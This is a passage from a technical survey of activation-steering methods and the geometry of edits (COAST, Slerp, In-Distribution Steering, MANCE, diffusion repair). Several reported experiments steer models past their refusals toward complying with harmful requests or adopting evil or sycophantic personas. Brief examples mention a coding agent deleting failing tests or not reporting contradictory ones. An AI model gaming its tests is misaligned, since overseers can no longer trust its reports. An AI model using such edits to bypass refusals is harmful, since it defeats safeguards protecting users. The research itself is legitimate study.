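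The experiments give little support to the idea that a model's own training data matter because they shorten the edit. Bodin and colleagues compared vectors from seven safety datasets, scoring each by the share of prompts on which steering at some strength reversed the model's response. On Tülu-3-8B, the three datasets from its own training averaged about 0.96 and the four others about 0.89. On Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, which isn't known to have trained on any of the seven, the same groups averaged 0.91 and 0.82. The gap was wider on Llama, so those three datasets are probably better in general. They also recorded the lowest strength that reversed each response, which comes closer to measuring how far the activation moved. On Tülu-3-8B, the median for one set of harmful requests was 5 or 6 whether they built the vector from the examples that looked most or least like training data.

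A vector that points partly along directions of high variance can also include unwanted content. In *Contrastive Covariance Subspaces for Activation Steering*, Xenos, Plitsis and colleagues (2026) filter the steering vector before adding it, keeping only the directions in which examples of the target concept vary more than examples of other concepts. To test the filter, they drew about 90 per cent of the examples for each of ten concepts from a single topic. The unfiltered vector then pointed largely towards the topic (a cosine of 0.85, where 1 means the same direction), and its score for steering quality fell from 0.565 to 0.306. The filtered vector had a cosine of 0.07 with the topic and scored 0.543. This is some evidence for caution about directions that vary across unrelated text, although the filter changes the direction of steering, not how much a change in each direction counts as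 distance.

### How COAST searches for the cheapest edit

Nguyen and colleagues' method, COAST, uses the second-moment matrix as M. It first rescales the activation h and the target direction d to length 1. The edited activation x must also have length 1, and its alignment with the target, x·d, must equal a chosen number α. Among the vectors that satisfy both conditions, COAST looks for the one with the lowest (x − h)ᵀM(x − h).

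If f is the direction of some other concept, changing the activation from h to x changes that concept's reading by f·(x − h). Averaging the square of this change over all other concepts gives the cost (x − h)ᵀM(x − h), where M is the average of ffᵀ. Nobody has a complete list of concepts, so Nguyen and colleagues consider taking the directions from a sparse autoencoder, a network that breaks activations down into a large dictionary of features. That would require training one for every layer, and it would ignore the tendency of some features to occur together. They instead use the activations themselves, setting M to the average of hhᵀ over 100,000 tokens of web text.

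We can picture the search on a globe with d at the north pole, where fixing x·d fixes the latitude. The shortest way to reach that latitude is to travel due north or south, a move called Slerp (spherical linear interpolation). COAST starts where Slerp ends and moves along the latitude to find a point that counts as a smaller edit by its own measure. A latitude is a circle on an ordinary globe, but for an activation with p entries it is a sphere of p − 2 dimensions, so COAST has far more points to choose from.

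Write r for √(1 − α²), the radius of the latitude. The steps are:

1. Take the part of h at right angles to d, scale it to length 1 and call it u. Start at x = αd + ru.
2. Compute 2Σ(x − h), the direction in which the cost rises fastest. Remove the parts of it that would change the length of x or its alignment with d.
3. Let v be the opposite of what remains, scaled to length 1. Move through an angle τ by replacing x with αd + (x − αd)cos τ + rv sin τ.

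Every step of the search ends exactly at the required latitude. Nguyen and colleagues prove that a continuous version of the search, started from the Slerp point, reaches the lowest possible value of its objective.

For example, suppose d = (1, 0, 0), h = (0, 0.6, 0.8) and α = 0.6, and the weights for the three entries are 1, 4 and 0.25. Slerp gives (0.6, 0.48, 0.64), which shrinks the second and third entries in proportion. The point with the smallest weighted distance from h is about (0.6, 0.58, 0.55). It nearly preserves the second entry, which has the largest weight, and shrinks the third more than slerp does. Excluding the required change along d, the weighted squared distance falls from 0.064 to 0.017.

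If Σ weights every direction equally, the starting point is already the best one and COAST reduces to Slerp. The same happens if we want to limit the worst change to any other concept and know only that these concepts are at or near right angles to the target.

The earlier covariance example did not constrain length. With a length constraint, the simple formula for δ no longer applies, and finding the exact answer requires solving an equation for one unknown. The constraint would also have left at most two possible vectors in that example, because the vector has only two entries and both its length and its alignment would be fixed.

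### What COAST gains, and over what

Nguyen and colleagues test COAST by steering models towards complying with harmful requests, the opposite of steering for safety. They count how often the models comply and measure the models' other abilities with 100 questions from each of six standard tests.

The gains over plain addition are large. On Gemma-2-9B, addition made the model comply with 30 to 40 per cent of the requests only at the price of a 10 to 20 per cent fall in performance on the tests. At equal rates of compliance, COAST was up to 20 per cent more accurate than addition. But Slerp, which doesn't use the second-moment matrix at all, does almost as well as COAST. These are percentages averaged over a range of steering strengths, with results on a set of school maths problems (GSM8K) shown separately:

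| Model | Compliance, Slerp | Compliance, COAST | Accuracy, Slerp | Accuracy, COAST | Maths, Slerp | Maths, COAST |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 51.67 | 52.13 | 65.95 | 65.70 | 67.65 | 68.80 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 52.68 | 54.76 | 60.10 | 60.43 | 60.29 | 62.57 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 7.64 | 6.93 | 71.41 | 71.39 | 61.74 | 62.03 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 19.28 | 19.48 | 71.88 | 72.17 | 83.39 | 85.21 |

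Average accuracy differs by at most a third of a percentage point, and Slerp is ahead on two of the four models. COAST does better at maths on all four. That might be a real effect, since a small disturbance has many chances to cause an error in a long calculation, but 100 questions provide only weak evidence.

So most of the advantage over addition must come from something that Slerp and COAST share. One candidate is the fixed length, but the way Nguyen and colleagues set the strength for each token is probably more important. They multiply the size of the token's original alignment with d by a number between −1 and 1 to get its target alignment. A token with an alignment of 0.3 ends up between −0.3 and 0.3, and a token with no alignment barely changes. Plain addition pushes every token by the same amount, and in these tests it does so at two places in every layer, whereas Turner and colleagues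 added their vector at one.

The experiments may also be a weak test of the second-moment matrix. To save time, they take a single step from the Slerp point instead of searching until the cost stops falling. With their step size and matrix scaling, that step can cover at most 0.6 of the distance that Slerp has already moved, and much less in directions with small weights. Where Slerp does better, Nguyen and colleagues suspect a different problem, that the weights are nearly equal and COAST's step overshoots the best point. Either way, the proof that the search reaches the lowest cost doesn't apply to a single step.

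### Does the damage measure predict damage?

For more direct evidence of their cost's value, Nguyen and colleagues applied plain addition and COAST to Qwen2.5-14B at many strengths, and computed the average cost and the accuracy each time. The correlation between the two was below −0.9 on all six tests, and they conclude that the cost reliably predicts loss of ability.

This doesn't show that the second-moment matrix is the right choice of weights, because almost any measure of size would do well here.

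Suppose we add a vector v at strength s. The squared length of the edit is s²‖v‖², and its weighted squared length is s²vᵀΣv. Their ratio doesn't depend on s, so within plain addition they correlate equally with accuracy. The matrix Σ could only affect how the points for addition compare with those for COAST, and the two methods also differ in several other ways. Any sensible measure of an edit's size grows with strength, and strong enough steering damages any model.

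A better test would compare edits that have the same length, or the same effect on behaviour, but different weighted distances. If the edits with smaller weighted distances did less damage, that would support using the weights. The comparison between COAST and Slerp is closer to this test, because COAST changes the endpoint to reduce the weighted distance while keeping the alignment fixed. In that comparison, accuracy hardly changes.

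### Should an edit keep the activation's length?

The usual reason for keeping an activation's length fixed is that natural activations at a given layer tend to have similar lengths. *Conditional Optimal Bridge for Riemannian Activation Steering* (2026) therefore treats them as points on a sphere and restores the original length after each edit.

*A Geometric Account of Activation Steering through Angle-Norm Decomposition* (Aparin and Gaintseva, 2026) tested this idea on seven models with 1 to 70 billion parameters. Activation lengths were fairly uniform in the middle and later layers of the Llama and Qwen models, but much less so in Gemma. The paper's probes for truthfulness, sentiment and toxicity did about as well from an activation's direction alone as from the whole activation, and little better than chance from its length alone. This seems to favour changing an activation's direction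 but not its length.

When the turn is large, slerp shrinks whatever else the activation represented, while addition makes the activation longer. Suppose an activation of length 10 is at right angles to the target and must end with a cosine similarity of 0.7 to it. Slerp gives a vector with 7 along the target and about 7.1 for everything else, a reduction of 29 per cent from the original 10. Addition keeps everything else at 10, but it has to add 9.8 along the target to reach the same direction, which increases the total length to 14.

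Aparin and Gaintseva found that, at high alignments, Slerp raised perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts ordinary text, much more than addition did. Slerp also reduced the models' accuracy on a general knowledge exam more. When they lengthened Slerp's result by a factor of 1.2 without changing its direction, perplexity at an alignment of 0.7 fell by a factor of about 1.8, while the scores for the intended effect changed by no more than about 2.5 points. The best factor may be higher, since 1.2 was the largest they tried and it gave the lowest perplexity in every run at that alignment.

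In the example, Slerp moves the activation by 7.6, the stretched version by 8.5, and addition by 9.8. Slerp is the smallest of these edits by plain distance, but it is the kind that did the most harm, which is awkward for anyone who measures edits this way.

Aparin and Gaintseva suggest that a strict limit on length leaves too little room for the other information the model needs, but their results show that this can't be the whole explanation. When they added the same vector to every token, the models behaved much the same whether or not the original lengths were then restored, even though the two edits differed only in length. How the turn is spread over the tokens also seems to matter. The lack of room shouldn't affect COAST's tests either, because the target alignment there is never larger than the original, so the rest of the activation doesn't need to shrink.

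### Distance depends on the choice of coordinates

An activation's entries are numbers in a coordinate system that training happened to produce. If we multiply every activation at some point in a network by an invertible matrix, and multiply the next layer's weights by the matrix's inverse, the two changes cancel. The network then computes exactly what it did before, but the distances between activations usually change.

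Cain (2026), in *Gauge Freedom and Metric Dependence in Neural Representation Spaces*, did this to a small network that classifies handwritten digits. Every prediction stayed the same, but the cosine between two activations changed by 0.13 on average. Cain also listed the ten nearest neighbours of each activation before and after. On average, 72 per cent of the neighbours that appeared in either list appeared in both.

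Changing the units also changes which edit is smallest, even though the network and the requirement stay the same. In the two-entry example, suppose we record the second entry in units half as large, so that its values double. The score is now the first entry plus half the second, and the shortest edit that raises it by 2 is (1.6, 0.8). In the original units, that edit is (1.6, 0.4), whereas the shortest edit before the change was (1, 1).

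*Iterative Erasure Count Is Not an Affine-Invariant Concept Dimension* (Jin, Dong and colleagues, 2026) proves that the same problem affects edits that remove a direction. A common way to count the directions a concept occupies is to train a probe, remove the direction it uses, and repeat until no probe works. In the paper's mathematical example, the label depends on a single hidden number, yet a change of coordinates that loses no information raises the count from one to two. In simulations, the procedure stopped after one removal in all 20 runs with the original coordinates, but made at least two removals in every run with each of the five altered versions.

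Letting the weights change along with the coordinates avoids this. In Mahalanobis distance, a change of units also changes the covariance matrix, so every distance stays the same. If the second entry is doubled, the smallest edit for M = Σ⁻¹ is still (1.88, 0.12) in the original units, but the smallest edit for M = Σ goes from (0.12, 1.88) to (1, 1). COAST uses the second-moment matrix as the weights, so it has the same weakness. The argument for COAST's distance takes f to be a direction that later layers read from. The second-moment matrix instead contains directions that earlier layers write to, and a change of units that stretches one kind of direction shrinks the other.

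Jin and colleagues stress that any set of weights passes this test if we convert it properly from one coordinate system to another, and that covariance is one choice among many. So passing the test doesn't make Mahalanobis distance correct.

The argument also applies to fewer language models than it may seem to. Many use RMSNorm, a step before each attention or feed-forward block that divides the activation by the root mean square of its entries, and so in effect by its length. Karasan (2026), in *Representation Measurements Under Function-Preserving Reparameterizations*, treats rotations and reflections as the changes of coordinates that leave what such a model computes unchanged. Stretching the residual stream in one direction would change the lengths that RMSNorm divides by. Rotations and reflections preserve all lengths and angles, so ordinary distance is well defined in the residual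 stream of these models, though it may not be the right thing to minimise.

Entries can be rescaled much more freely just after the normalisation step, where the model multiplies each one by a learned factor and passes the result straight to a layer of weights. Doubling one of these factors and halving the weights that multiply that entry doubles the entry but leaves the output unchanged, as in the example with the units. COAST edits activations after normalisation, so an edit's length and its weighted size both depend partly on how training happened to divide the scale between the factors and the weights.

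## Keeping the edit among states the model naturally produces

All the distances so far compare an edited activation with the original one. We can instead ask how natural the edited activation is, but researchers mean at least four things by this:

- Some prompt makes the model produce exactly this activation, so it is reachable.
- Many natural states lie close to it, so it has high density.
- The edit moved it only in directions in which similar natural states differ from one another.
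- A second model, trained to generate activations, would be likely to produce it.

Suppose a model's natural states lie on a circle of radius 10 around (0, 0), and we edit the state (10, 0). Moving it to (0, 10) takes a long edit, but natural states are just as common there. Moving it to (0, 0) takes a shorter edit, but leaves it 10 units from any natural state. Moving it to (10, 1) follows the direction in which nearby states vary, and misses the circle by only 0.05. Even (0, 10), which is on the circle, is probably not a state that any prompt produces, because a circle has infinitely many points and each prompt produces only one.

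### Why no prompt reproduces a steered state

Reachability, the strictest of these standards, requires that some prompt make the model produce the edited activation. *Steered LLM Activations are Non-Surjective* (Mishra, Khashabi and Liu, 2026) proves that ordinary steering almost surely does not meet this standard.

A prompt is a finite string of tokens from a finite vocabulary, so there are only countably many prompts (one could number them 1, 2, 3 and so on without missing any). Each prompt produces one activation at a given layer and position, so the natural states there are countable too. Adding a steering vector v to a natural state r gives another natural state r′ only if v equals r′ − r exactly, and there are only countably many such differences. The possible vectors form a continuum, so a vector drawn at random has probability zero of equalling any of these differences.

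Researchers compute steering vectors from the model's own activations, so the vectors aren't random. For difference-of-means vectors, Mishra and colleagues therefore treat the model's weights as random instead. They write the squared distance between a steered state and a natural one as a function of the weights. If the model's components are smooth enough, this function is either zero for all weights or zero only on a set of weights with no volume. To rule out the first case, they construct, for every pair of prompts, a setting of the weights at which the distance isn't zero. In a model that starts from random weights, the probability that a steered state exactly matches a natural one is therefore zero. They rely on an earlier proof that ordinary training doesn't undo this kind of property.

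The theorem requires at least two examples with the behaviour and two without it. With one of each, the steering vector would be the difference between two natural states, and adding it to one would give the other. Someone could also deliberately choose such a vector, but Mishra and colleagues prove that the match would then almost surely fail at the next token.

The proof ignores the rounding that computers do, so two activations could coincide in practice. However, experiments on a model with heavily rounded (4-bit) numbers gave the same results as the others.

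In their main experiments, Mishra and colleagues tested two steering vectors, one that removes refusal and one that adds an "evil" persona, on ten prompts each in three small chat models from the Llama, Qwen and Gemma families. A search procedure called SipIt tries every token in the vocabulary at the first position, keeps the one whose activation matches, and moves on to the next position. It recovered the original prompts from natural activations, but on steered activations it always failed at the first token. When the researchers took the closest token at each position instead, they usually recovered the original prompt, even at high steering strengths, and the model gave its normal, unsteered answer to that prompt.

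Failure at the first token is weak evidence because the model has only one natural state there for each token in its vocabulary, and a shift by a fixed vector was unlikely to land on another of them. The procedure also considers only prompts of the original length. A further test allowed longer prompts by putting up to 64 harmful requests, each with a compliant answer, before a new request. With 32 or more examples, Llama refused less often, but its activations were further from the steered ones than they were with no examples. Some of that distance may come from the extra text, which changes the activations whatever the model does next.

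A model can show the same behaviour without being in the same state. When Mishra and colleagues forced Llama-3-8B-Instruct to begin its answer with the word "Here", it complied with 93 per cent of 572 harmful requests, up from 4 per cent. With steering, it complied with 99 per cent. On a version of the model with extra safety training, the forced word never worked, but steering still succeeded 91 per cent of the time. So we can't tell from steering's success whether users could get the same result by writing a prompt.

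Exact reachability can't be the standard for choosing edits, because it doesn't separate good edits from bad ones. A random nudge too small to change a single word of the output fails this test just as surely as a vector that reduces the output to gibberish. A useful standard of naturalness has to come in degrees, and the theorem doesn't establish how close a steered activation is to the nearest natural one.

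### The strongest edit inside a region

One graded standard uses a region that holds most of the natural states of the desired kind. Vogels, Wong and colleagues (2025), in *In-Distribution Steering*, use such a region to set the steering strength separately for each token:

1. Divide a set of prompts into those on which the model shows the target behaviour and those on which it doesn't, and record the activation at the last token of each. The steering vector v is the usual difference of means.
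2. Find the directions in which these activations vary most, and keep enough of them to cover 40 per cent of the total variance.
3. Within those directions, compute the Mahalanobis distance of each target example from the target average, and set a bound that 95 per cent of the distances fall below.
4. At each token, add αv, with the largest α that keeps the activation within the bound. Finding it only requires solving a quadratic equation.

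They steer only at layers where v separates the two sets of prompts well.

For example, suppose we measure positions in standard deviations from the target average, with a bound of 2 and v = (1, 0). An activation at (−3, 1) enters the region when α reaches 1.27 and leaves it when α passes 4.73. The method uses 4.73, although 1.27 is the smallest edit that reaches the region, so the bound limits the edit without making it small. An activation at (−3, 3) never enters the region, so the method uses α = 3, which brings the activation as close as possible, to (0, 3).

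Vogels and colleagues tested six models with 1 to 9 billion parameters. They compared their method with plain addition at a fixed strength and with MERA, which adds just enough of v to raise the activation's score to a threshold. MERA makes the shortest edit that reaches the required score, so comparing their method with it comes close to comparing plausibility with proximity.

These are averages over the six models on three free-text writing tasks. The effect is the share of the possible improvement that steering achieved, so raising the rate of a behaviour from 20 to 60 per cent scores 0.5. It is negative if steering made things worse. Perplexity is in brackets (lower is better).

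| Task | In-Distribution Steering | MERA | Addition at strength 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal | 0.86 (5.8) | −0.22 (14.5) | 0.84 (5.1) |
| Made-up answers | 0.25 (4.5) | 0.27 (4.8) | 0.06 (4.2) |
| Short-sighted rewards | 0.52 (3.9) | 0.49 (3.7) | 0.05 (3.6) |

Plain addition did about as well as In-Distribution Steering on refusal, with slightly more fluent text, and MERA did about as well on the other two tasks. In-Distribution Steering's advantage is that the same settings worked on all three. On Gemma-2-2B, its average strength ranged from 0.12 on refusal to 0.33 on short-sighted rewards without anyone tuning it. MERA's collapse on refusal is weak evidence about shortest edits in general, because Vogels and colleagues had calibrated its threshold on a set of spam messages. They also didn't test a method that varies the strength by a similar amount without keeping the edit inside the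 region, so it isn't clear how much of the benefit comes from staying inside it.

The region is an ellipsoid, which can enclose empty space. In the circle example, every natural state is 1.4 standard deviations from the average, while the empty centre has a Mahalanobis distance of zero and so counts as the most typical point. The method also doesn't check the directions that contain the 60 per cent of the variance it drops, although adding v moves the activation in those directions too. Keeping more of the variance made steering less effective, which Vogels and colleagues attribute to the difficulty of judging distances in many dimensions.

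Having few examples would make the estimate worse, and examples might well be scarce where developers most want to steer the model. If a coding agent almost never reports that its tests contradict one another, there is little data for fitting a region for honest reporting.

Several of the tasks concern safety, but an activation inside the region isn't necessarily safe. In the worked example for refusal, the aim is to make Gemma-2-2B answer a harmful request from a user who asks which symptoms to describe to a doctor to get amphetamines. The model gives fluent advice under In-Distribution Steering, but breaks down into repeating the word "here" under MERA.

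### Small steps along local directions

Avitan, Goldberg and Elazar (2026), in *MANCE*, avoid fitting one shape to all the data. They study concept erasure, which changes activations so that a probe can no longer detect a chosen attribute. They assume that natural states lie near an activation manifold, a thin and possibly curved region of activation space. Their estimates give this some support. In the sycophancy data, the activations have hundreds or thousands of entries but vary locally in only about 34 to 53 independent directions.

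Their Manifold Constraint Hypothesis is that, among edits with the same effect on the target concept, those that stay on the manifold do less damage to other concepts. The method built on it repeats these steps for 60 rounds:

1. Take a small neural network trained to detect the concept, and find the direction in which its output changes fastest at the current activation.
2. Find the nearest natural states, and the main directions in which they differ from one another.
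3. Keep only the part of the detector's direction that lies along those, giving more weight to directions in which the neighbours are more spread out.
4. Move the activation along the result, by at most a tenth of its average distance from the neighbours.

Every eight rounds, the method trains a new detector to find any remaining traces of the concept. The neighbours always come from the unedited activations, so the local directions describe natural variation near the edited activation's current position.

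Each step needs a cap because a local direction is only a flat approximation to a curved surface. From (10, 0) on the circle, a step of 1 along the local direction ends 0.05 outside the circle, while a step of 5 ends 1.18 outside it. Even with a cap, small errors can build up because nothing in the procedure pulls the activation back to the circle. Sixty steps of length 1, each at right angles to the radius, would take it from 10 to about 12.6 units from the centre.

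The cap also becomes looser where data are sparse. The activation can move by up to 0.5 in one round if its neighbours are 5 units away on average, and by up to 4 if they are 40 units away. Avitan and colleagues designed it this way so that activations in sparse regions don't fall behind the others. However, they acknowledge that their estimate of the manifold gets worse where natural states are sparse or the surface curves strongly, so the cap allows the longest steps where the directions are least reliable.

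The method was tested in 119 settings. Thirty-nine combine 13 language models with three concepts (sycophancy, gender and safety). The other 80 cover 40 facial attributes in an image model, each with two sets of control attributes. Each method was allowed to lower a probe's accuracy on the control concepts by at most a fixed number of percentage points. A new probe then measured how much of the erased concept was still readable, scored as the probe's accuracy minus the accuracy of always guessing the most common answer.

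With a limit of 3 points, the full version, MANCE++, left an average of 0.0 points of the concept readable across the 39 language settings and stayed within the limit in 37 of them. The strongest competing method, Obliviator, left 4.0 points. The difference was largest for gender, which is hard to erase without also damaging information about profession. With a limit of 5 points, MANCE++ removed all the gender information the probe could detect in 12 of the 13 models, while Obliviator did so in none.

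These results show that the method works well, but they don't isolate the effect of staying on the manifold. To test that effect, Avitan and colleagues compared MANCE++ with a version that could move in any direction. With a limit of 3 points, the unrestricted version left 9.8 points readable and stayed within the limit in only 30 settings. The researchers take this as strong support for the hypothesis.

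The comparison isn't as well matched as it looks.

Each step subtracts a multiple of the activation's projection on the chosen direction. MANCE++ sets the multiple to respect a cap on how far the activation moves, so the multiple is large when the projection is small. The unrestricted version had no cap and used the average multiple, about 29, for every activation. Suppose two activations have projections of 0.02 and 1, and the cap lets each move by 1. The capped method uses multiples of 50 and 1. Applying their average, 25.5, to both would move the first by 0.51 and the second by 25.5. The unrestricted version may therefore have done more damage because some of its steps were far too long, regardless of direction. A better test would keep the cap and remove only the restriction on direction.

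In the safety setting, the erased attribute is a label from a dataset of chatbot responses, recording whether people judged each response safe. Avitan and colleagues test the edited activations with probes and don't have the model generate text from them. The setting therefore has little to do with preventing unsafe behaviour. Erasing the attribute might even be harmful, since a model that can't tell safe responses from unsafe ones would have trouble avoiding the unsafe ones.

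### Repairing a steered activation

An ellipsoid and a set of local directions both rely on simple assumptions about shape. In *Learning a Generative Meta-Model of LLM Activations*, Luo, Feng and colleagues (2026) instead train a large diffusion model to generate activations. Diffusion models, which many image generators use, learn to remove noise added to real examples. The researchers trained versions for two Llama models, each on one billion activations recorded from a middle layer while the Llama model read web text.

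To steer, they first add a steering vector in the usual way. They then mix the result with an equal amount of random noise and have the diffusion model remove the noise in 20 steps. Each step moves the activation towards the kind the diffusion model learned in training. They hope this removes oddities that no natural state would have, while keeping the intended concept. The procedure doesn't guarantee this, so the required effect has to be checked afterwards.

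One check on the network used the Fréchet distance to compare its output with real activations. For the smaller Llama, the best version scored 0.53, against 0.22 between two samples of real activations. For the larger one, the scores were 5.93 and 2.60. The gap is hard to interpret because this distance uses only the averages and covariances of the two sets. It couldn't distinguish the circle from a filled disc with the same covariance.

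Luo and colleagues tested the repair step on three kinds of steering, using other language models to score the outputs for fluency and for how strongly they expressed the concept. In all three, repairing the activations gave a stronger effect at the same fluency. In one example of steering towards positive sentiment with plain addition, the model continued "as a young child," by repeating that the writer was a very good student. With the repair, and at the same fluency score, it wrote an ordinary sentence about a story the writer had always loved.

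The gains came mostly at strengths where the steering vector is at least as long as a typical activation, and plain addition has already damaged the text at those strengths. Two of the published examples of an evil persona compare outputs with a fluency score of 34 out of 100. The improvement should be much smaller for small edits. Still, diffusion models trained with more computing power gave better steering, which is good evidence that the benefit comes from what they have learned about natural activations.

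The repair step also moves activations away from their original values, even when they haven't been steered. When Luo and colleagues added noise to unsteered activations and then removed it, the larger Llama became slightly worse at predicting text. Its average prediction error (the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the correct next token) rose by 0.05, or by 0.09 for the chat version. They suggest that giving the network the clean activation as well as the noisy one could reduce this increase.

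Where training data are thin, the diffusion model will still produce an activation, probably one that resembles more common states. Web text, for example, rarely includes an agent deciding whether to delete a failing test. Encouragingly, the diffusion model transferred from the base version of Llama to the chat version with only minor losses. But it handles each token separately, so it can produce an activation that is likely on its own but doesn't fit the surrounding text. Luo and colleagues suggest that the diffusion model's error could flag unusual activations.

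In their tests for unwanted behaviour, they steer the model to be evil, sycophantic or prone to inventing facts, whereas a safety edit would reduce these traits. They show that repair strengthens the traits at a given level of fluency.

### Following a curve

Some concepts have a natural order, such as days of the week or people's ages. For these, *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior* (Wurgaft, Rager and colleagues, 2026) replaces the straight line of ordinary steering with a curve.

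The researchers ask Llama 3.1 8B questions like "What day is four days after Monday?" and record activations at layer 28. After reducing these to 64 dimensions, they average all the activations with the same correct answer and fit a smooth curve through the seven averages, which form a loop. To steer from one day to another, they replace the model's activation with successive points along the curve. For comparison, they also use points along the straight line between the same two averages.

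On the curve, the model's answer moves through the days in order. On the straight line, it jumps between days that aren't adjacent, and near the middle the model sometimes gives more probability to unrelated tokens than to any single day. Wurgaft and colleagues measured how far the model's output probabilities strayed from those it produces without intervention, averaged along each path (lower is more natural):

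| Concept | Curve | Straight line |
|---|---|---|
| Weekdays | 0.34 | 0.93 |
| Months | 0.36 | 1.09 |
| Letters | 2.42 | 6.95 |
| Ages | 5.21 | 13.49 |

They also describe the curve as the shortest path when the weight given to each unit of movement depends on where the activation is. The matrix M used to measure an edit then changes from place to place, and is larger where natural states are rare. On the circle, suppose each unit of movement counts as 1 near the natural states and 3 elsewhere. Going from (10, 0) to (−10, 0) straight through the middle covers 20 units and has a weighted length of up to 60. Going around the edge covers 31.4 units and has a weighted length of 31.4, so it counts as the shorter path.

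This measures a path, but a steering edit normally takes effect in a single jump. If the goal is to get all the way from Monday to Friday, both methods end at the same activation, so they make the same edit. The curve matters when the edit has to stop partway, such as when a developer wants to reduce a tendency without removing it.

With two dimensions, the curve becomes a surface, and steering along it can help limit side effects. In one experiment, the model learned from its prompt that a set of words formed a 5 × 5 grid. Steering along the surface changed the model's position in one direction and barely affected the other, while steering in a straight line again made the position jump between locations.

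The method needs labelled examples in a known order. Wurgaft and colleagues have seven averages, one for each day of the week. The smoothness of the fitted curve determines the path between them, and there is no data to check it. Replacing an activation with a point based on averages may also discard details specific to the prompt, though this matters little when every prompt asks the same kind of question. None of the tasks concern unsafe behaviour. An agent either edits a test file or leaves it alone, and it isn't obvious what would lie between those two options in the way that other days lie between Monday and Friday.

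Sarfati, Bigelow and colleagues (2026), in *The Shape of Beliefs*, give an example in which the collateral effect is a single number. They show Llama-3.2-1B a long list of whole numbers drawn from a normal distribution. After about 100 of them, the model's probabilities for the next number closely match that distribution. They then collect activations from lists with averages between 300 and 700, all with a standard deviation of 100, and find that the activations lie along a curve.

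Suppose the edit must move the model's average from 300 to 500. Going halfway along the straight line towards 700 gets the average right but makes the predictions far too spread out. An even mixture of the distributions around 300 and 700 would also have an average of 500, with a standard deviation of about 224. Following the fitted curve moves the average to 500 and keeps the spread near 100. Using a series of probes to choose the path also preserves the spread, but only between about 300 and 500. Sarfati and colleagues note that their evidence is limited to numerical settings like this one.

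Sarfati and colleagues describe the straight-line edit as pushing the model off the manifold, but the model can also produce widely spread predictions without being edited. In another experiment, the average of a list switched abruptly from 300 to 700. The average of the model's predictions adjusted quickly, but their spread became much wider and took about 300 tokens to narrow again. The straight-line edit may therefore leave the model close to a state it naturally produces when it is less certain. This can't be the whole explanation, because Sarfati and colleagues also found that the steered predictions no longer followed a normal distribution. Still, a rule that accepted any natural state would accept these uncertain states too. The curve excludes them because Sarfati and colleagues built it only from lists with a standard deviation of 100, and so decided in advance what the edit should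 leave unchanged.

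## When an unnatural state does harm, and when it does not

People who want edits to stay natural usually rely on an argument with four steps:

1. Training adjusted the later layers only on natural states.
2. So their response to other states is unpredictable.
3. So an edit that leaves the natural region is likely to damage the model's abilities.
4. So edits should stay inside that region.

The starting point is nearly true by definition, because ordinary training doesn't involve steering. But the earlier layers kept changing during training, so the later layers processed many activations that the finished model no longer produces. The other steps need evidence, and so does the assumption that common edits move activations outside the natural region.

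### How edits produce unnatural states

Mishra and colleagues' theorem doesn't settle this, because a state that no prompt reproduces could still lie very close to natural ones. *Addressing Divergent Representations from Causal Interventions on Neural Networks* (Grant, Han and colleagues, 2025) examines edits that researchers make to learn how a model works. Many of these edits replace some entries of one activation with the matching entries of another.

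Suppose the natural states of one class fill a disc of radius 10 around (0, 0). A swap that takes the first entry from (10, 0) and the second from (0, 10) gives (10, 10), which is 14.1 from the centre and so 4.1 outside the disc. This is the worst case, and for a disc of radius r it ends r√2 from the centre. The same swap with (6, 8) and (8, 6) gives (6, 6), which is inside the disc. If we pick both states at random from the disc, only about one swap in ten leaves it.

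Grant and colleagues also prove a general version. If no swap ever leaves the natural region, the region must contain every combination of the values that each entry takes somewhere in it, because any such combination can be built by swapping in one value at a time. If the region also contains all the points between any two of its members, it must be a box with sides parallel to the axes. A ball or a tilted ellipsoid therefore always allows some swap that ends outside it.

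They then measured how far edited activations were from natural ones for three common methods on language models. One adds a difference-of-means vector. Another replaces each activation with a sparse autoencoder's reconstruction of it. The third, distributed alignment search (DAS), learns a change of coordinates in which one part of the vector carries a chosen variable, and swaps that part between two runs. They used the earth mover's distance, which is the least average distance that the points in one set must move to match the other set. For all three methods, this distance was larger than the distance between two sets of natural activations, including the autoencoder, whose reconstructions aren't meant to change anything.

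So common edits produce unnatural states. Grant and colleagues don't conclude that the methods are invalid, because a state's distance from natural states doesn't show how later layers handle it.

### How later layers respond to unfamiliar states

Models often hardly respond to an unnatural state. *Evidence for feature-specific error correction in LLMs* (2026) describes experiments that rotate an activation at an early layer, keeping its length fixed, and record the smallest angle at which the state near the end of the model changes by more than a threshold. Small rotations of natural activations don't cross this threshold, and the angle needed to cross it is larger in some directions than in others.

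*Characterizing stable regions in the residual stream of LLMs* (2024) reports a similar pattern over longer distances. Moving gradually between two prompts' activations just after the first layer typically crosses a single border, where the output changes sharply. It changes very little elsewhere. These borders are absent in untrained models and become sharper with more training and in larger models. Points partway between two prompts are probably not natural states, yet most of them give almost the same output as one of the endpoints. An edit's effect depends mainly on which side of the border it ends on, and a short edit can cross it.

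Later layers can also undo part of an edit. In *Detecting the Disturbance* (2025), the projection on an added steering vector shrinks roughly exponentially over the following layers. *Transformer Dynamics* (2025) finds that activations moved far away in the middle layers tend to return towards their usual path, while those moved at the very start or just before the end vary widely. *The Remarkable Robustness of LLMs* (2024) suggests one reason why models recover. Because each layer adds to the residual stream, training may build many short parallel computations, so that the model doesn't depend heavily on any one of them.

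This recovery both helps and hurts steering, because layers that shrink whatever an edit added will shrink its intended effect along with its side effects. A shrinking projection onto the edited direction doesn't show that the edit has become harmless, because the edit may already have changed other directions.

"Unpredictable" is therefore too strong a word for modest edits. It better fits edits that are large, near a border, or near the end of the model.

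### Departures that later layers ignore

If the next layer uses only the sum of two entries, adding (5, −5) to them has no effect because the sum stays the same, even if the resulting activation looks strange. Grant and colleagues call the set of such directions a null space, and they extend the idea to all computation after the edit. This condition is hard to meet in a transformer because every later layer reads the residual stream, and the change must not affect any of them.

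Their other harmless case involves entries that normally vary together. Suppose later layers use the exact value of the first entry but only the sign of the second, and the natural states are (2, 1) and (6, 3). Putting the second entry of (2, 1) into (6, 3) gives (6, 1), which never occurs naturally. The second entry is still positive, so the model behaves as it did at (6, 3). More generally, natural states may fill only part of the area inside a decision boundary, so an edit can leave that part without crossing the boundary.

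### Hidden pathways

An unnatural state can also switch on parts of the network that natural states never use, which Grant and colleagues call hidden pathways. They illustrate this with a network of three units that reads an activation with four entries, h₁ to h₄. Each unit outputs zero if its total is negative:

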